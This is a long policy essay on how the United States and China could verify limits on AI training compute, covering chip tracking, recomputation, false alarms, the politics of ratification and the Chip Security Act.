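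Electricity records can help identify sites that might be secret data centres, because a data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cryptocurrency mines, smelters and chemical plants also draw power steadily, and the world probably has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, most of which have nothing to do with a secret project. A rival country's electricity companies would also have to hand over their records.

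Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part of verification to fail as the limit on compute falls. If governments track all new chips, they need to search only once, when the agreement begins, but that search would have to cover every chip sold before then. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that anyone can rely on finding secret data centres, so they would rather track chips from the factory.

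People who work on AI projects may notice violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not counting the builders, electricians and suppliers who would also know about a large data centre. An agreement could let inspectors meet such people regularly and in private, and reward those who reported a violation. Scher and Thiergart think such programmes are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because a government could involve only a few people whom it trusts and watches closely. They also expect AI to take over some of the work, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation. An American senator may well doubt that a Chinese engineer would risk reporting one.

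A hidden stock of chips becomes more dangerous over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. If the requirement halved every year, for example, 10,000 hidden chips could do after three years what would have taken 80,000 at the start. Better ways of training one model across many scattered sites also increase the danger, because inspectors then have to find several small sites instead of one large one. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification could keep a given ability out of reach forever. They think its role is to watch the most advanced systems, so that governments have time to prepare defences before others catch up.

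### Establishing what the chips did

Even if inspectors knew where every chip was, they would still have to show that nobody had used the declared ones for an undeclared run. That is difficult because training a model and running a finished one both consist of simple arithmetic. Inspectors could read the code, which needs no new technology, but the code and the model are among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

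Much of the research is about ways around this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at Oxford University, says an ideal scheme would show that a rival is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. The group's main report on the subject, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), made pessimistic technical and political assumptions so that its conclusions would be more robust, according to a summary of the same name by IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the report. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies.

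One such tool is partial recomputation. The data centre's operator keeps a register of its training runs, with the data and settings for each and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. Inspectors choose intervals at random. For each one, a separate group of chips, which both sides have checked and guard together, starts from the saved copy, repeats the training and outputs only whether the result matches the next copy. If the records for 5 percent of the intervals were false, repeating 60 intervals would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, by the same arithmetic as for the serial numbers. The checking therefore takes far less compute than the original run.

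Researchers have demonstrated versions of this in experiments, but nobody has built the shared facility. An operator might be able to invent records that pass the test, so Baker and colleagues say inspectors would need further checks. Two honest runs may also differ slightly, because chips round numbers as they calculate and don't always add them in the same order. Inspectors have to allow some difference or make both sides use software that always gives identical results.

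Recomputation shows that the declared work took place, but it doesn't show that the chips did nothing else. To show that, inspectors need an account of all the time the chips were available. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 3.2 percent of the total. To prove that no such run took place, the operator must account for about 97 percent of the year's chip-hours. A site with 100,000 chips would have to account for about 99.7 percent.

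Even honest records may be inexact. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, because training software often repeats calculations to save memory. The report would omit a third of the work, though nobody cheated. Sensors that measure electricity use could help check the total, but they have errors too. Inspectors will accuse honest operators if they tolerate only small gaps between reports and measurements, but tolerating large gaps means missing violations.

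Another approach is to make a large training run physically difficult. Training at scale depends on very fast connections between thousands of chips, whereas answering users' questions needs only small groups. Inspectors could examine the cables and leave cameras behind to check that an operator had connected its chips in groups of, say, 128, with only slow links between the groups. They wouldn't need to see any code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need something soon. But it would hamper some lawful uses, such as generating video, and better methods of training over slow links could defeat it. It also suits only the higher compute limits, because by the earlier arithmetic a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months.

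### Chips that report on themselves

The most ambitious idea is for the chip to report what it has done. The chip would start up only with system software that both sides had approved. This software would record which program ran and on what data, and sign the record with the chip's private key. An inspector could check the signature and learn whether the work followed the rules without seeing the model.

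Nvidia, Huawei and Google have introduced or announced some of the security features that monitoring would need, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some of these in a trial with Anthropic to test a model confidentially. That trial did not have to withstand a government determined to cheat, and Baker and colleagues expect that the features in current and coming chips are not strong enough to do so. They note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after selling the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust chips that the other's companies might have designed or made.

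A separate device might be easier to trust. Designers could put a small secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a case that disables the chip if anyone opens it. Both sides could examine this simpler processor closely, and technicians could add it to chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart thought one version would take one or two years to develop and another year to make in quantity. Research on this family of devices received only $4.1 million in grants in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues.

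### What governments could use now

The table gives Scher and Thiergart's estimates of lead times, along with their ratings of how feasible each method is.

| Method | Lead time | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year | High |
| Inspectors counting chips on site | Under 1 year | High |
| Satellite images of large sites | Under 1 year | High |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | High |
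| Comparing power use with a known pattern | Under 2 years | High |
| Location verification by response time | 2–4 years | High |
| Partial recomputation | 1–5 years | Medium |
| Secure processors that monitor chips | 2–5 years | Medium |

They made these estimates in November 2024, so some of the shorter periods have already passed. But they assumed that governments would want the technology and pay for its development. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues still found that many of the technologies had yet to be built or tested under attack, and gave no dates of their own.

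Every method governments could use within a year either counts physical things or restricts them. Most methods that would show how a company used its chips, without anyone reading its code, are still in development. Scher and Thiergart conclude that access can often make up for missing technology. If the two governments were frightened enough to admit each other's inspectors, they could start with people and cameras and add devices later.

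The researchers disagree about which part is hardest. Koopmanschap and Barten believe governments can already control the chips they know about, because as a last resort they can switch off a whole data centre. Scher and Thiergart think telling one use of chips from another is difficult in itself, and warn that a government could hide training from simple power measurements at a cost it could afford. Both can be right, because switching off a data centre prevents a violation without showing whether one took place. A president could not do that every time the evidence was unclear, since the data centre might be serving hospitals and banks. Koopmanschap and Barten also say they did not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which the Senate would ask about.

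The proposals also differ in their methods. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals, Harack and colleagues include cryptographic proof that a training run took place but do not propose rerunning the declared work. Baker and colleagues include both methods, as do Scher and Thiergart.

### Why a missile is easier to check

INF Treaty inspectors had to watch the destruction of 2,692 missiles, which could not be used again afterward. Leading AI chips are harder to monitor, partly because there are about 7,500 times as many, but mainly because they stay in use under almost any agreement and their owners can switch them to a different task within an hour. An inspector who finds a chip answering customers' questions therefore learns little about what it did the day before.

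The two kinds of violation also leave different evidence. An SS-20 was a large missile that needed a trained crew, while a secret training run leaves a model, a file that fits on a few disks. If inspectors arrive after the run has ended, they may find only ordinary chips doing ordinary work and whatever records the operator chose to keep.

Negotiators could make violations easier to prove by banning hidden chips themselves, as the INF treaty did with missiles. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Inspectors who found a larger undeclared group could establish a violation without knowing what the chips had been used for. According to Baker and colleagues, a simple cap on how many chips a country may own has the same advantage.

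A president looking for political cover might therefore prefer a cap on chips to a rule about training, even if the rule addresses people's worries about AI more directly. But a cap makes it more important to find hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider the hardest task.

### Two false alarms a month

Detecting violations is only half of what a monitoring system has to do, because it must also avoid accusing the innocent. Suppose, for illustration, that monitors check 200 data centres once a month, and that a check at an honest site wrongly raises an alarm 1 percent of the time. They make 2,400 checks a year, so they get about 24 false alarms. Suppose also that one site breaks the agreement once during the year, and that the monitors have a 90 percent chance of catching it. The share of alarms that are real is then

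0.9 / (0.9 + 24) ≈ 3.6 percent

The monitors are right 99 percent of the time at honest sites, but more than 96 percent of their alarms are false because honest sites are so much more common than violations. More frequent checks would catch violations sooner but also produce more false alarms. Weekly checks would produce about 104 false alarms a year.

Two alarms a month would be hard for any leader to manage. A president who accused China after each one would nearly always be wrong, and would soon lose the credibility needed when an alarm was real. Keeping quiet would risk a leak, after which opponents could say that the monitors had found 24 suspected violations in a year and that the White House had done nothing about any of them. The White House could correctly reply that almost all such alarms are false, but that would sound like an excuse. American data centres would set off false alarms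 too. If half of the 200 sites were American, Chinese officials could cite about twelve a year against the United States.

An alarm should start an inquiry. Baker and colleagues set out steps in which monitors first ask for an explanation, then examine the site more closely. If doubts remain, they can ask for more intrusive access than the agreement normally allows, and in extreme cases they can demand that the operator switch off the chips while they investigate. Nuclear inspectors work similarly. When the International Atomic Energy Agency gets an unclear result, it commonly has the plant's whole stock of material counted again, which is slow and expensive.

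Suppose that each closer look clears 90 percent of the remaining false alarms and confirms 90 percent of the real ones.

| Stage | False alarms left in a year | Chance of catching the violation | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine check | 24 | 90% | 3.6% |
| After a focused investigation | 2.4 | 81% | 25% |
| After a more intrusive inspection | 0.24 | 73% | 75% |

After two follow-ups, the president would face a false accusation about once in four years instead of twice a month. But the chance of detecting a guilty site would fall from 90 percent to 73 percent. To be satisfied, the legislator in the earlier example would then have to think compliance was more than 54 percent likely, instead of more than 43 percent.

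These figures also assume that each stage can correct errors from the one before. If an unusual but lawful program produces misleading power readings, more readings from the same sensors will not correct the error. The follow-up needs a different kind of evidence, such as recomputing some of the work or interviewing the engineers. It also has to be quick, because a 90-day run could finish while the two governments are still arguing about access.

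A president could prepare for this by announcing before the vote how many false alarms to expect and what will happen after each one. Nitze did something similar when he told senators that some missiles might stay hidden. The announcement would give opponents a number to quote, but the first alarm would then surprise no one. A joint commission could handle the early inquiries in private, as the one set up under the INF treaty did, and publish the totals each year. Determined sceptics would still suspect that the rival had removed evidence before the inspectors arrived.

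### What a president could tell a sceptical senator

Supporters of such an agreement already use Reagan's language. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post on the blog amodo, quotes "Trust, but verify" and argues that verification technology would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other, which is more than a careful president would promise for now.

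With inspectors on site, a US president could say that Americans had counted the chips in China's declared data centres and were checking whether any left. If Taiwan, South Korea and the other chip-making countries cooperated, he could add that very few new chips were being diverted. He could also say that a site with 100,000 chips would be hard to hide, but he could not promise to find one with 1,000. He could not yet say what the declared chips had been used for, unless China let inspectors read its code or accepted slow links between groups of chips.

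The senator would then ask how much damage 1,000 hidden chips could do. When asked the same about missiles, Nitze could answer that a hidden force would decay without tests and trained crews. The answer for chips is that a country with 1,000 secret ones would struggle to overtake a country with hundreds of thousands. This holds as long as the biggest models are the ones that matter. It is weaker if a much smaller model could help someone make a biological weapon, or if better algorithms soon let 1,000 chips do what now takes many more.

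A president could explain some verification methods more easily than others. Anyone can understand an inspector with a list of serial numbers, but few senators could judge whether a signed record from a secure processor was genuine, so they would look for somebody they trusted to judge it. Baker and colleagues recommend that intelligence agencies and other experts try to break each device before anyone relies on it. These tests would improve the devices, and they could also reassure senators, who wouldn't need to understand the processor if American specialists could testify that they had spent a year trying to fool it and failed. If the specialists did fool it, the president could drop the device before the vote, which would do him far less harm than having an opponent reveal the same flaw after he had signed.

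## Would politicians in Washington and Beijing accept chip monitoring as reassurance?

As of early December 2026, the American and Chinese governments had no AI agreement that a president could defend with chip counts and location checks. They had set up talks on AI and promised to warn each other about serious incidents, but they had not agreed to any limits or checks. Congress was close to passing a bill on tracking AI chips. The bill's sponsors want to use tracking to keep American chips out of China, which gives Beijing a reason to distrust chip monitoring in general.

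### What the two governments have agreed so far

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Bloomberg's *Seven Hours in Geneva Hotel Highlight US-China Struggle on AI* (2024), roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours. The Americans gave a long presentation that covered transparency and monitoring, the Chinese raised worries about export controls, and the meeting ended without a concrete agreement. That November, President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that the White House put this in a written statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it.

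Trump and Xi added a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. Their summit in Washington still ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The two governments described the arrangement in almost the same words but gave it different names. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). It was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). A government that kept quiet about an accident would therefore not clearly have broken a promise.

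Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel, described the next steps in a speech on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also said that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. This gave him some political cover, because he could recommend the talks without vouching for China.

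Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's account but doesn't mention military decisions.

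Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picked its own target would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

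Monitoring would be hard even if the text were clear. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approved every recommendation within seconds would formally comply with the rule, and an inspector who arrived later would see only the approvals. By contrast, the US and Chinese militaries already meet to review how well they have followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). They can do this without inspectors because each crew sees what the other ship or aircraft did.

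Trump hardly needed political cover for the Shenzhen understanding, because the United States gave up no weapons or chips under it. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Neither president wants to slow down

Political cover is useful only to a leader who wants to make a risky agreement, and neither president seems to want one that would slow AI development. When Amodei published his plan for pacing AI in September, China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI. Amodei had made this reply easy because his essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful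 AI chips or the machines for making them (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

Trump was no more receptive. He said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax". In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but he also called for care because the technology had some bad elements.

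Chinese officials have shown more concern about the risks than their reply to Amodei suggests. Mint reports that China's cyberspace regulator issued an updated safety framework that stresses monitoring whether AI might move beyond human control. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Even the Global Times editorial argued that excluding China from AI innovation would increase the risk of losing control of the technology. These statements don't commit anyone to a limit, but officials could support one later without contradicting themselves.

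Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that she thinks Beijing will ask: if the United States wants cooperation on the safety of advanced AI while it restricts China's access to advanced chips, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" Nobody in Washington has answered that question in detail.

### How chip tracking won hawkish support

Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House version's sponsors came from both parties and included Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the smuggling these lawmakers wanted to stop. A shell company in a country such as Malaysia imports restricted chips legally, relabels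 them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

Nvidia resisted chip tracking. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that an industry group that included Nvidia said tracking was untested and might not be technically feasible. But Transformer reported that researchers had already demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100.

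In March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over exports of Nvidia chips to China, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none. The committee's version did not force companies to install location tracking or a remote shut-off, and it allowed some existing business practices to count as security measures, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Moolenaar's committee nevertheless promoted the bill as a requirement for location verification, in a press release summarised in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. This ambiguity may have contributed to the unanimous vote.

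A scandal at Nvidia gave the Chip Security Act new momentum in November. News reports linked Huang to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company under investigation for export violations, and said American intelligence suspected her of spying for China. Beijing calls the accusation unfounded. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already contained the act and two bills to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that sponsors from both parties used the scandal to demand that all three stay in, and that the administration discussed the bills with Congress without endorsing them.

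Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last legislator who had to agree, and he did so on 3 December, just before opening a televised hearing with Huang. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign because he wanted the defence money.

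According to Eastland, the Commerce Department would have to require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This wording allows weak enforcement. Depending on the department's rules, a company might comply by keeping better stock records, without any check on where the chips are.

By then Nvidia had changed its position. Three days before the hearing, it said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software lets Nvidia confirm the identity and location of chips during US government audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but that Nvidia has announced no penalties for customers who refuse.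 The software covers just over 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million leading AI chips Epoch AI counted worldwide.

CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that Huang conceded smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. He also testified that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025 after Nvidia staff visited a Megaspeed data centre and some employees there did not want them to examine the systems. Nvidia treated reluctance to admit inspectors as a sign of guilt, much as Washington did with Iraq.

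### Would these hawks accept inspectors in America?

Cotton, Moolenaar and their colleagues have shown that American hawks will support chip monitoring, but not that hawks would support it as part of an agreement, where monitoring would work quite differently.

| | Tracking under the Chip Security Act | Monitoring under a US–China agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Advanced chips that leave the United States | Chips in both countries, including Chinese designs |
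| What raises an alarm | A chip turns up in China | A declared chip goes missing or an undeclared one turns up |
| Who sees the results | The US government | Both governments, or an inspector they share |
| What Americans must open | Nothing | Their own data centres |
| What China gains | Nothing | The same information about American chips |

The sponsors' stated reasons also count against an agreement. Moolenaar wants to stop the Chinese Communist Party from using American technology to advance its AI. Scott says in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that the door to China "must be slammed shut". Someone who expects the United States to win has little to gain from slowing both sides equally.

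Suppose the doubtful legislator from the earlier example puts the chance of Chinese compliance at 0.7 and counts the exposure of American secrets as a loss of 0.2. If a working agreement is worth 1 to her, she needs monitors to catch cheating about 53 percent of the time. If it is worth only 0.4, because she would rather stay ahead, her expected gain falls to 0.28. Even if monitors caught every violation, she would expect to lose 0.15 from cheating and 0.2 from exposure, or 0.35 in all, so she votes no. Perfect monitoring could persuade her only if a working agreement were worth more than 0.5 to her.

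Many senators may think the exposure is larger than that. In September the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of American models. A senator who believes this would probably see a Chinese inspector in an American data centre as another route to the same secrets. Similar fears about missile plants led the Reagan administration to cut its own inspection plan in 1987, even though the Soviet Union was not a commercial rival to the plants' owners.

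The sponsors could still help a future president in a narrower way. As a committee chairman, Cotton sees secret intelligence, so he resembles the informed endorser in the ratification model. If he and Moolenaar spend several years telling colleagues that location checks catch smugglers, they will find it harder to call the same checks worthless in an agreement. But they could fairly reply that the checks might not work against the Chinese government. A smuggler wants a working chip to resell, whereas a government could take hundreds apart to learn how to copy their private keys.

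Some members of Congress want limits on AI, but they are mostly not the ones worried about China. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. To ratify an agreement, a president would need votes from people who share her fears about AI and from people who share Scott's fears about China.

### "Distrust and verify"

China hawks already have a phrase that a president could borrow. In a July 2020 speech at the Nixon presidential library, Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, recalled Reagan's "trust but verify" and said that the United States must "distrust and verify" with the Chinese Communist Party. He was attacking decades of engagement with China and had no arms agreement in mind. But taken literally, the phrase allows for one, because the rival must promise something before the United States can verify it.

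A senator who used the phrase would not have to claim that Beijing was sincere. But in the earlier example, no level of monitoring could persuade a legislator who put the chance of compliance at one third or less. A listener who takes "distrust" as seriously as Pompeo did therefore has no reason to sign. The phrase would work best on people who already half believe that China would comply but don't want to sound as if they do.

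Trump has offered more hopeful language. In September 2025 he told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He didn't propose monitoring AI itself or explain how the system would work. But a president who dislikes international regulation was proposing international verification, and he could do so because he presented it as a feat of technology. He or a successor could describe chip monitoring in the same way, as American engineering that detects cheating.

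Such language would run into trouble because of the choice of treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because American officials thought it would endanger biodefence work and companies' secrets. China has long supported a verification protocol. If Washington revived the idea of inspections, Beijing could accept it in public and then ask when inspectors would visit American laboratories.

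### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

On 31 July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained backdoors, hidden features that would let an outsider track, control or disable it. Nvidia had designed the H20, a less powerful chip, to comply with American export rules for China. The Trump administration had stopped the sales in April and said earlier in July that they could resume.

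The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in advanced chips, and American experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was mature. So the regulator in Beijing was already using the Chip Security Act, then only a bill, as evidence against American chips. It published no technical proof of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips had one, and its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should never contain kill switches or backdoors because hackers could exploit them.

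A commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked how anyone could trust Nvidia and said the company had to prove convincingly that its chips were secure. The Chinese side was demanding proof about the same device that Americans wanted to use for verification. That demand is reasonable but hard to satisfy, because proving that a chip has no hidden features is far harder than showing inspectors a feature that exists.

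Chinese officials may also have issued the security warning about the H20 because they wanted their companies to buy Chinese chips. In November 2026 Bessent spoke of a "paucity of orders" from China even for the more powerful H200, which Washington allowed Nvidia to sell under licence. He thought the Chinese were trying to build up their own chip industry and were probably many years behind. Whatever the motive, an American tracking system could report on fewer chips if Chinese data centres used fewer American ones. An agreement would have to cover Huawei's chips as well, and American senators might well suspect backdoors in those.

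In the H20 affair, Chinese officials objected to tracking and remote shutdown together, but an inspector needs only the location data. A device that reports where a chip is but cannot disable it might alarm Beijing less, because it would give Washington less power over Chinese data centres. It would also appeal less to American hawks, some of whom would like to be able to switch off smuggled chips.

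### Whom a Chinese leader has to satisfy

The theory of political cover assumes a leader who answers to voters or legislators, but Xi doesn't face competitive elections. In *To Agree or Not to Agree* (2025), Goldfien argues that a hawk's advantage, credibility at home, matters most where voters can punish a leader. A dove who doesn't face that threat is free to act on what he wants, so Goldfien expects doves to make peace more reliably in autocracies.

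Goldfien's evidence comes from two cases that differ in most other respects. Reagan and the Israeli prime minister Menachem Begin were elected hawks whose reputations helped them win support at home. Gorbachev and the Egyptian president Anwar Sadat were doves who could make bold offers because few people could vote them out. Goldfien also finds that the autocrats valued a hawk who could get his own country to accept a deal, while the hawks valued a partner who really wanted one.

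Autocrats may still answer to senior figures in the party, the army or the security services. Goldfien argues that a hawkish reputation doesn't help much with them either, because they can judge an agreement for themselves. They are often experienced in foreign affairs and may be the leader's own source of information.

A visible inspector reassures an American voter who has never read an intelligence report, but a Chinese general has specialists who can tell him how well the monitoring works and what it would reveal. He would care more about what the agreement exposed than how it looked. For Xi, useful political cover might be a private assessment by his own engineers that a monitoring device gave away no secrets.

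The relevant officials probably include the army's leaders, the Ministry of State Security, the cyberspace regulator and the ministries that are building up China's chip industry. Xi has removed several of the most senior generals since 2023, which suggests that the army can't easily overrule him. But he relies on the security agencies to tell him what foreign inspectors might be doing, and an agency that opposed an agreement could exaggerate the danger. The cyberspace regulator has warned about losing control of AI and has also accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors. If it or the Ministry of State Security certified a device as safe, that could give leaders in Beijing the kind of political cover that a hawkish senator's support gives leaders in Washington.

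Goldfien's argument has weaknesses as a guide to Xi. Both of his cases, Sadat and Gorbachev, ended in peace, so they can't show how often a dovish autocrat tries to make peace and fails. Neither leader was safe just because he didn't have to win elections. Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, after he made peace with Israel, and hardliners in Gorbachev's own government tried to overthrow him in 1991. Such attacks are rarer than lost elections but do the leader more harm, so an autocrat may be as cautious as a democrat.

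The larger difficulty is that Xi has no reputation as a dove. In Goldfien's theory, an autocrat as free as Xi could make a generous offer if he wanted to, so a lack of political cover wouldn't explain why he hasn't. It would be more likely that he doesn't want an agreement on the terms available.

### What equal monitoring could offer both sides

Supporters of a joint system think better design could answer many of these suspicions. In September 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement from Venice. The signatories included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. They called for researchers from different countries to work together on developing and testing ways to check claims about AI safety without exposing secrets, possibly with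 features in chips. The Chinese signatories could not commit their government, but their support makes it harder to dismiss verification as a purely American idea.

Joint design would address the problem that the H20 dispute exposed. The device could be a separate secure processor like those researchers have proposed, but without the power to switch anything off. Neither side would have to trust the other's factory completely. Suppose China receives 1,000 devices, picks 500 at random to take apart and installs the rest. If an American agency had tampered with ten of them, the chance that all ten escaped examination would be about (1/2)¹⁰, or 0.1 percent. American inspectors could later remove installed devices at random to check whether China had altered them.

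Selecting devices at random can't reveal a flaw in the shared design, because every device would have it. Engineers from both countries would need to study the design closely, but the better they understood it, the more they would learn about how to defeat it. American, Russian and international nuclear experts faced a similar problem between 1996 and 2002, when they worked on instruments that could measure a secret weapon component and show only whether it passed. They made technical progress, but the two governments never put the system into use.

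Equal access would matter most when Beijing explained the agreement to the public. Chinese state television could show Chinese inspectors entering an American data centre, which would answer the charge that the United States wanted only to contain China. The Soviet inspection post outside the missile plant in Utah gave Gorbachev a similar benefit. China has also accepted inspections on equal terms since 1997, when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors have visited its chemical plants under rules that also apply to American plants.

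The two governments would first have to decide whether equal inspection meant the same number of visits or the same percentage of sites. If the United States declared 300 data centres and China 100, for example, 20 visits a year to each country would cover 7 percent of the American sites and 20 percent of the Chinese ones. To cover the same percentage, China would have to make three times as many visits as the United States. A Chinese official could reasonably call equal numbers unfair, and an American senator would object to equal percentages. Making the Chinese inspectors more prominent would help the agreement's image in Beijing and hurt it in Washington.

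### Why export controls stand in the way

The best reason to doubt that monitoring could reassure both sides is that Washington is using information about where chips are to keep them away from China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including those they rent in foreign data centres. Monitoring would require Beijing to give a list of its chips to a government that is trying to limit their number.

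Coe and Vaynman's trade-off applies here too, because the list would reveal much more than whether China was complying. If Bessent is right that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind, inspectors would confirm the weakness and show where it was worst, and American officials could tighten their controls accordingly. If Bessent is wrong and Chinese companies have more chips than Washington thinks, revealing them would invite a tougher crackdown on smuggling. Either way, China has good reason to keep the numbers secret even if it doesn't plan to cheat.

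Salib objects that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. This objection applies to the monitoring as well as to the limits, because accurate chip counts would help hold China there. Supporters of joint monitoring can correctly reply that a neutral device doesn't favour the side that is ahead, but the agreement it enforces does.

This obstacle comes from policy, so a change of policy could reduce it. The United States could license better chips for Chinese data centres that accepted location checks and inspections, and open some American data centres to inspection in return. Chinese companies would then gain chips by agreeing to monitoring, which is one possible answer to Lee's question about what cooperation would look like. A president could tell hawks that the United States had a way to locate each chip sold to China.

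Congress is considering a measure that would make it harder for a president to trade better chips for inspections. The AI Overwatch Act, which is in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, would bar sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. During that time, a president could offer little beyond the H200, which Chinese companies are hardly buying.
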